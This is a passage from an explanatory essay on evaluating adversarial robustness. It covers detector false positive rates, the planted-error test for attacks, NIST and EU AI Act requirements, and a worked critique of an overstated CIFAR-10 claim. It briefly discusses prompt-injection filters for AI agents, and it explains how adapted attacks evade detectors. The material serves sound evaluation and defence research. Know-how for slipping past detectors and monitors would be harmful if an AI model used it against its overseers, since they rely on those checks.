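A system that rejects every input is immune to adversarial examples but useless. A detector that rejects 40% of inputs at random will catch about 40% of attacks. Anyone who reports how many attacks a detector catches must therefore also report its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it rejects.

Most detectors compute a suspicion score and reject inputs above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more harmless inputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of attacks caught against the share of harmless inputs rejected (the false positive rate) at every threshold. Without the curve, readers cannot tell whether a detector that catches 90% of attacks with a 10% false positive rate is better than one that catches 70% with a 1% false positive rate. The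 attacks used to produce the curve must also be adaptive, or the curve shows only how well the detector recognises old attacks.

Even a low false positive rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. If 1,000 of a million inputs are attacks, a detector that catches 95% of attacks and rejects 5% of harmless inputs raises 950 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones, so only about one alarm in 54 is real.

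The same arithmetic affects AI agents, which may read many texts for one task. If a filter wrongly blocks 5% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, an agent that reads ten texts will meet at least one false alarm in 40% of its tasks. Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and concluded that most published evaluations of agent security leave out the false positive rate, but gave no count. The omission matters. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, attack success rates alone would not have shown how many ordinary tasks agents failed to complete with PIGuard.

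### Testing the attack with planted errors

The checklist suggests trying a new attack on a model built to be weak. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) turned this into a systematic test. They change the defended model slightly so that every image tested is certain to have an adversarial example, then run the developers' own attack on it. If the attack can't find these examples, its failure on the original model is very weak evidence of robustness.

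For an ordinary neural network, the test works as follows:

1. Take a test image and draw 999 random points in its perturbation set, all slightly inside the edge.
2. Draw one more point at a corner of the set, where every value has changed by the full budget.
3. Keep all the layers of the network except the last, and train a new last layer that gives the original image and the 999 inner points one label and the corner point another.
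4. Run the original attack on the new two-class model, starting from the image.

The corner point is the planted adversarial example. If the new layer can't separate it perfectly from the other points, the evaluator skips that image. The evaluator also rescales the new layer's outputs to the range of the original logits, because some attacks fail only when logits are very large or small. The test score is the share of images on which the attack finds an adversarial example, either the planted one or another nearby. Zimmermann and colleagues require a score of at least 0.95.

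They also attack the modified model with random guesses. If guessing succeeds nearly as often as the real attack, the test is too easy to show anything. The evaluator can make it harder by adding inner points or moving the boundary between the two labels closer to the planted point. If the test is too hard, though, even a good attack might miss the tiny region it has to find. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and relaxing it until the attack almost always succeeds, then checking that random guessing still does much worse.

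A detector needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted example must go undetected. But the detector was built for the original task and may rarely flag anything in the modified one, so an attack that ignores it could pass. The inverted version therefore requires the attack to find an example that the detector flags. An attack must take the detector into account to pass both versions.

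Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. The original attacks failed it for 11 of them. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues went on to break the other two:

| Defence | Test score, original attack | Reported robust accuracy | Test score, new attack | New robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with a teacher-guided curriculum | 0.04 | 60.15% | 1.0 | at most 1% |
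| ML-LOO, a detector | 0.26 regular, 0.63 inverted | 99% | 0.99 | below 12% |

The evaluation code for the first defence had a fault. The network rescales values using statistics of the images it processes, and the code let these statistics change during the attack. Freezing them and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 broke the defence. The original attack on ML-LOO ignored the detector. The new attack tried to fool the classifier while making the network's internal features resemble those of an ordinary image.

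Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to move each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the mistake on images the model already got wrong. The test could not detect this flaw because the modified model labels every starting image correctly. In the other, the test was too easy, because random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time even with ten times as many inner points.

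An attack may also break the defence but fail the test, as four of the improved attacks did. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that still stronger attacks exist for these defences. This is plausible, but the test may have been too hard in some cases. All 13 original evaluations were flawed, so we cannot tell from them how often the test would reject a sound evaluation.

A comparison on a single defence suggests that an attack's test score rises with its strength. The developers' PGD attack left the defence with 32.32% accuracy, AutoPGD with 8.16% and FAB with 0.71%. As Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder, the scores of the two weaker attacks fell, while FAB still found an error every time.

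Pintor and colleagues check for faults inside gradient attacks, whereas planting errors works for any kind of attack, including transfer attacks and attacks that use only the model's final label. The main restriction is that the model needs a last layer the evaluator can replace, which some designs, such as classifiers based on generative models, may not have. Zimmermann and colleagues ask the developers of unusual defences to design their own tests.

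They also conclude that showing an attack was inadequate should be enough to reject the evidence for a defence, even if nobody has yet found adversarial examples for it. Similarly, a critic can reject a mathematical proof by pointing to a mistake in it, without showing that the theorem is false. I think they are right, because otherwise a claim backed by a worthless test would stand until somebody had time to attack it.

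### NIST and European law

Official documents call for evidence of robustness but mostly don't specify how to produce it. Vassilev and colleagues write that researchers who propose a defence should also try to break it, because its value depends on how well it withstands unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones. They acknowledge that such testing is difficult and slow, and that results are often impossible to compare because the field lacks reliable benchmarks. Their report is voluntary guidance, and it doesn't recommend how much risk an organisation should accept.

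They also want robustness, accuracy and other properties measured together and compared on a Pareto plot. A plot of accuracy against robustness, for instance, shows each model as a point. A model that is better on both axes is an improvement for every user. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, for example, beats Mądry and colleagues' on both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. When each of two models is better on one axis, neither is simply an improvement on the other, and the choice depends on what the user needs.

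Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures against adversarial examples, which the Article defines as inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake.

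The Article does not specify an attack, perturbation budget or minimum score. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Until such methods exist, two providers could test the same model in different ways and get very different scores. Cinà and colleagues, who cite the Article as a reason for their work, warn that a certificate based on a weak attack may be invalid. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in the provisions and want their analysis to inform the harmonised standards, which companies can follow to show that they comply.

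It is also uncertain how far the Act covers AI agents. Chu points out that the Act does not list them as high-risk systems, so Article 15 does not apply to most of them. Chu also argues that the Act fails to address attacks that reach an agent through its tools or memory. The wording on inputs designed to cause a mistake seems broad enough to include planted instructions, but it includes no guidance on how to test for them.

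### Advice and practice

Adaptive testing has become common, but Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defences and showed that many adaptive tests are still too weak. Checking that a paper has an "adaptive attack" section is therefore not enough, because the attack may have had no chance of working, as the low scores in Zimmermann and colleagues' test show.

Independent checks are much rarer than new defences. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted one paper that re-evaluated defences for every ten that proposed them. They thought re-evaluation would be worthwhile even if every developer followed all their advice. Research on agents seems to have repeated an early stage of this history. Chu reports that most evaluations of agent security still use a fixed attack strategy, which matches what Nasr and colleagues found for language model defences. Chu again gives no count, and a single person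 classified the papers.

### Reading a claim line by line

Suppose a paper claims that its CIFAR-10 classifier keeps 85% accuracy under ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255, 70% under a one-step attack at the same budget, and 60% at ε = 0.5. The budgets limit the ℓ∞ distance, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the test set's ten classes are equally common.

The claim of 85% needs strong evidence because it is more than 11 points above the 73.71% robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network under AutoAttack. The attack used only ten steps, and the paper omits its step size, number of restarts and loss. It also omits clean accuracy and whether the attack had access to the whole defence. At best, 85% is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

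The one-step result lowers that bound to 70%, because the adversary can use the one-step attack. It also shows that the PGD run was inadequate, since on at least 15% of the images a single step found an error that ten steps of PGD missed in the same perturbation set. The PGD steps may have been too small, the code may have contained a bug, or the defence may mask its gradients. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss after every step for one image. If the search makes no steady progress, a smaller step may help.

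Counting an image as an error if either attack succeeds on it could lower the figure again. Suppose clean accuracy is 94% and both attacks leave the existing 6% of errors as they are. PGD then causes new errors on 9% of images and the one-step attack on 24%. Combined accuracy is 61% if these images are all different, but stays at 70% if the one-step attack's new errors include all of PGD's.

The claimed 60% robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 is impossible, because the adversary can turn every image into the same grey square, and the classifier's prediction for that square is right for only one class in ten. Randomizing the predictions wouldn't help, since the square contains no information about the original image and the expected accuracy is still 10%. The only exception is a system that can reject inputs, since it could reject the grey square, but its evaluation would then need to report the false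 positive rate.

Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 is therefore at most 10%, and the attack missed an error on at least half of the images. The grey square tests the attack as a planted adversarial example would, and it takes no effort to make. The results at 8/255 deserve even less trust if the same code produced them.

The paper's own results support only a modest statement: the classifier's robust accuracy is at most 70% at 8/255 and at most 10% at 0.5, and the PGD attack missed errors that are known to exist. To say more, the developers would have to repair the attack, adapt it to the defence and run it with other kinds of attack until more steps and restarts made no difference. They could then write something like this, with the blanks filled in:

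> On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the classifier has a clean accuracy of __%. We attacked the complete defence with full knowledge of its design and weights, allowing ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. Accuracy under attack was __%, counting an image as robust only if every attack failed on it. This is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Doubling the number of attack steps lowered the measured accuracy by __ points. The attacks found errors we had planted on __% of the images tested. The code, weights and all attack settings are public.

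To claim that robust accuracy is at least some figure, they would need a proof.
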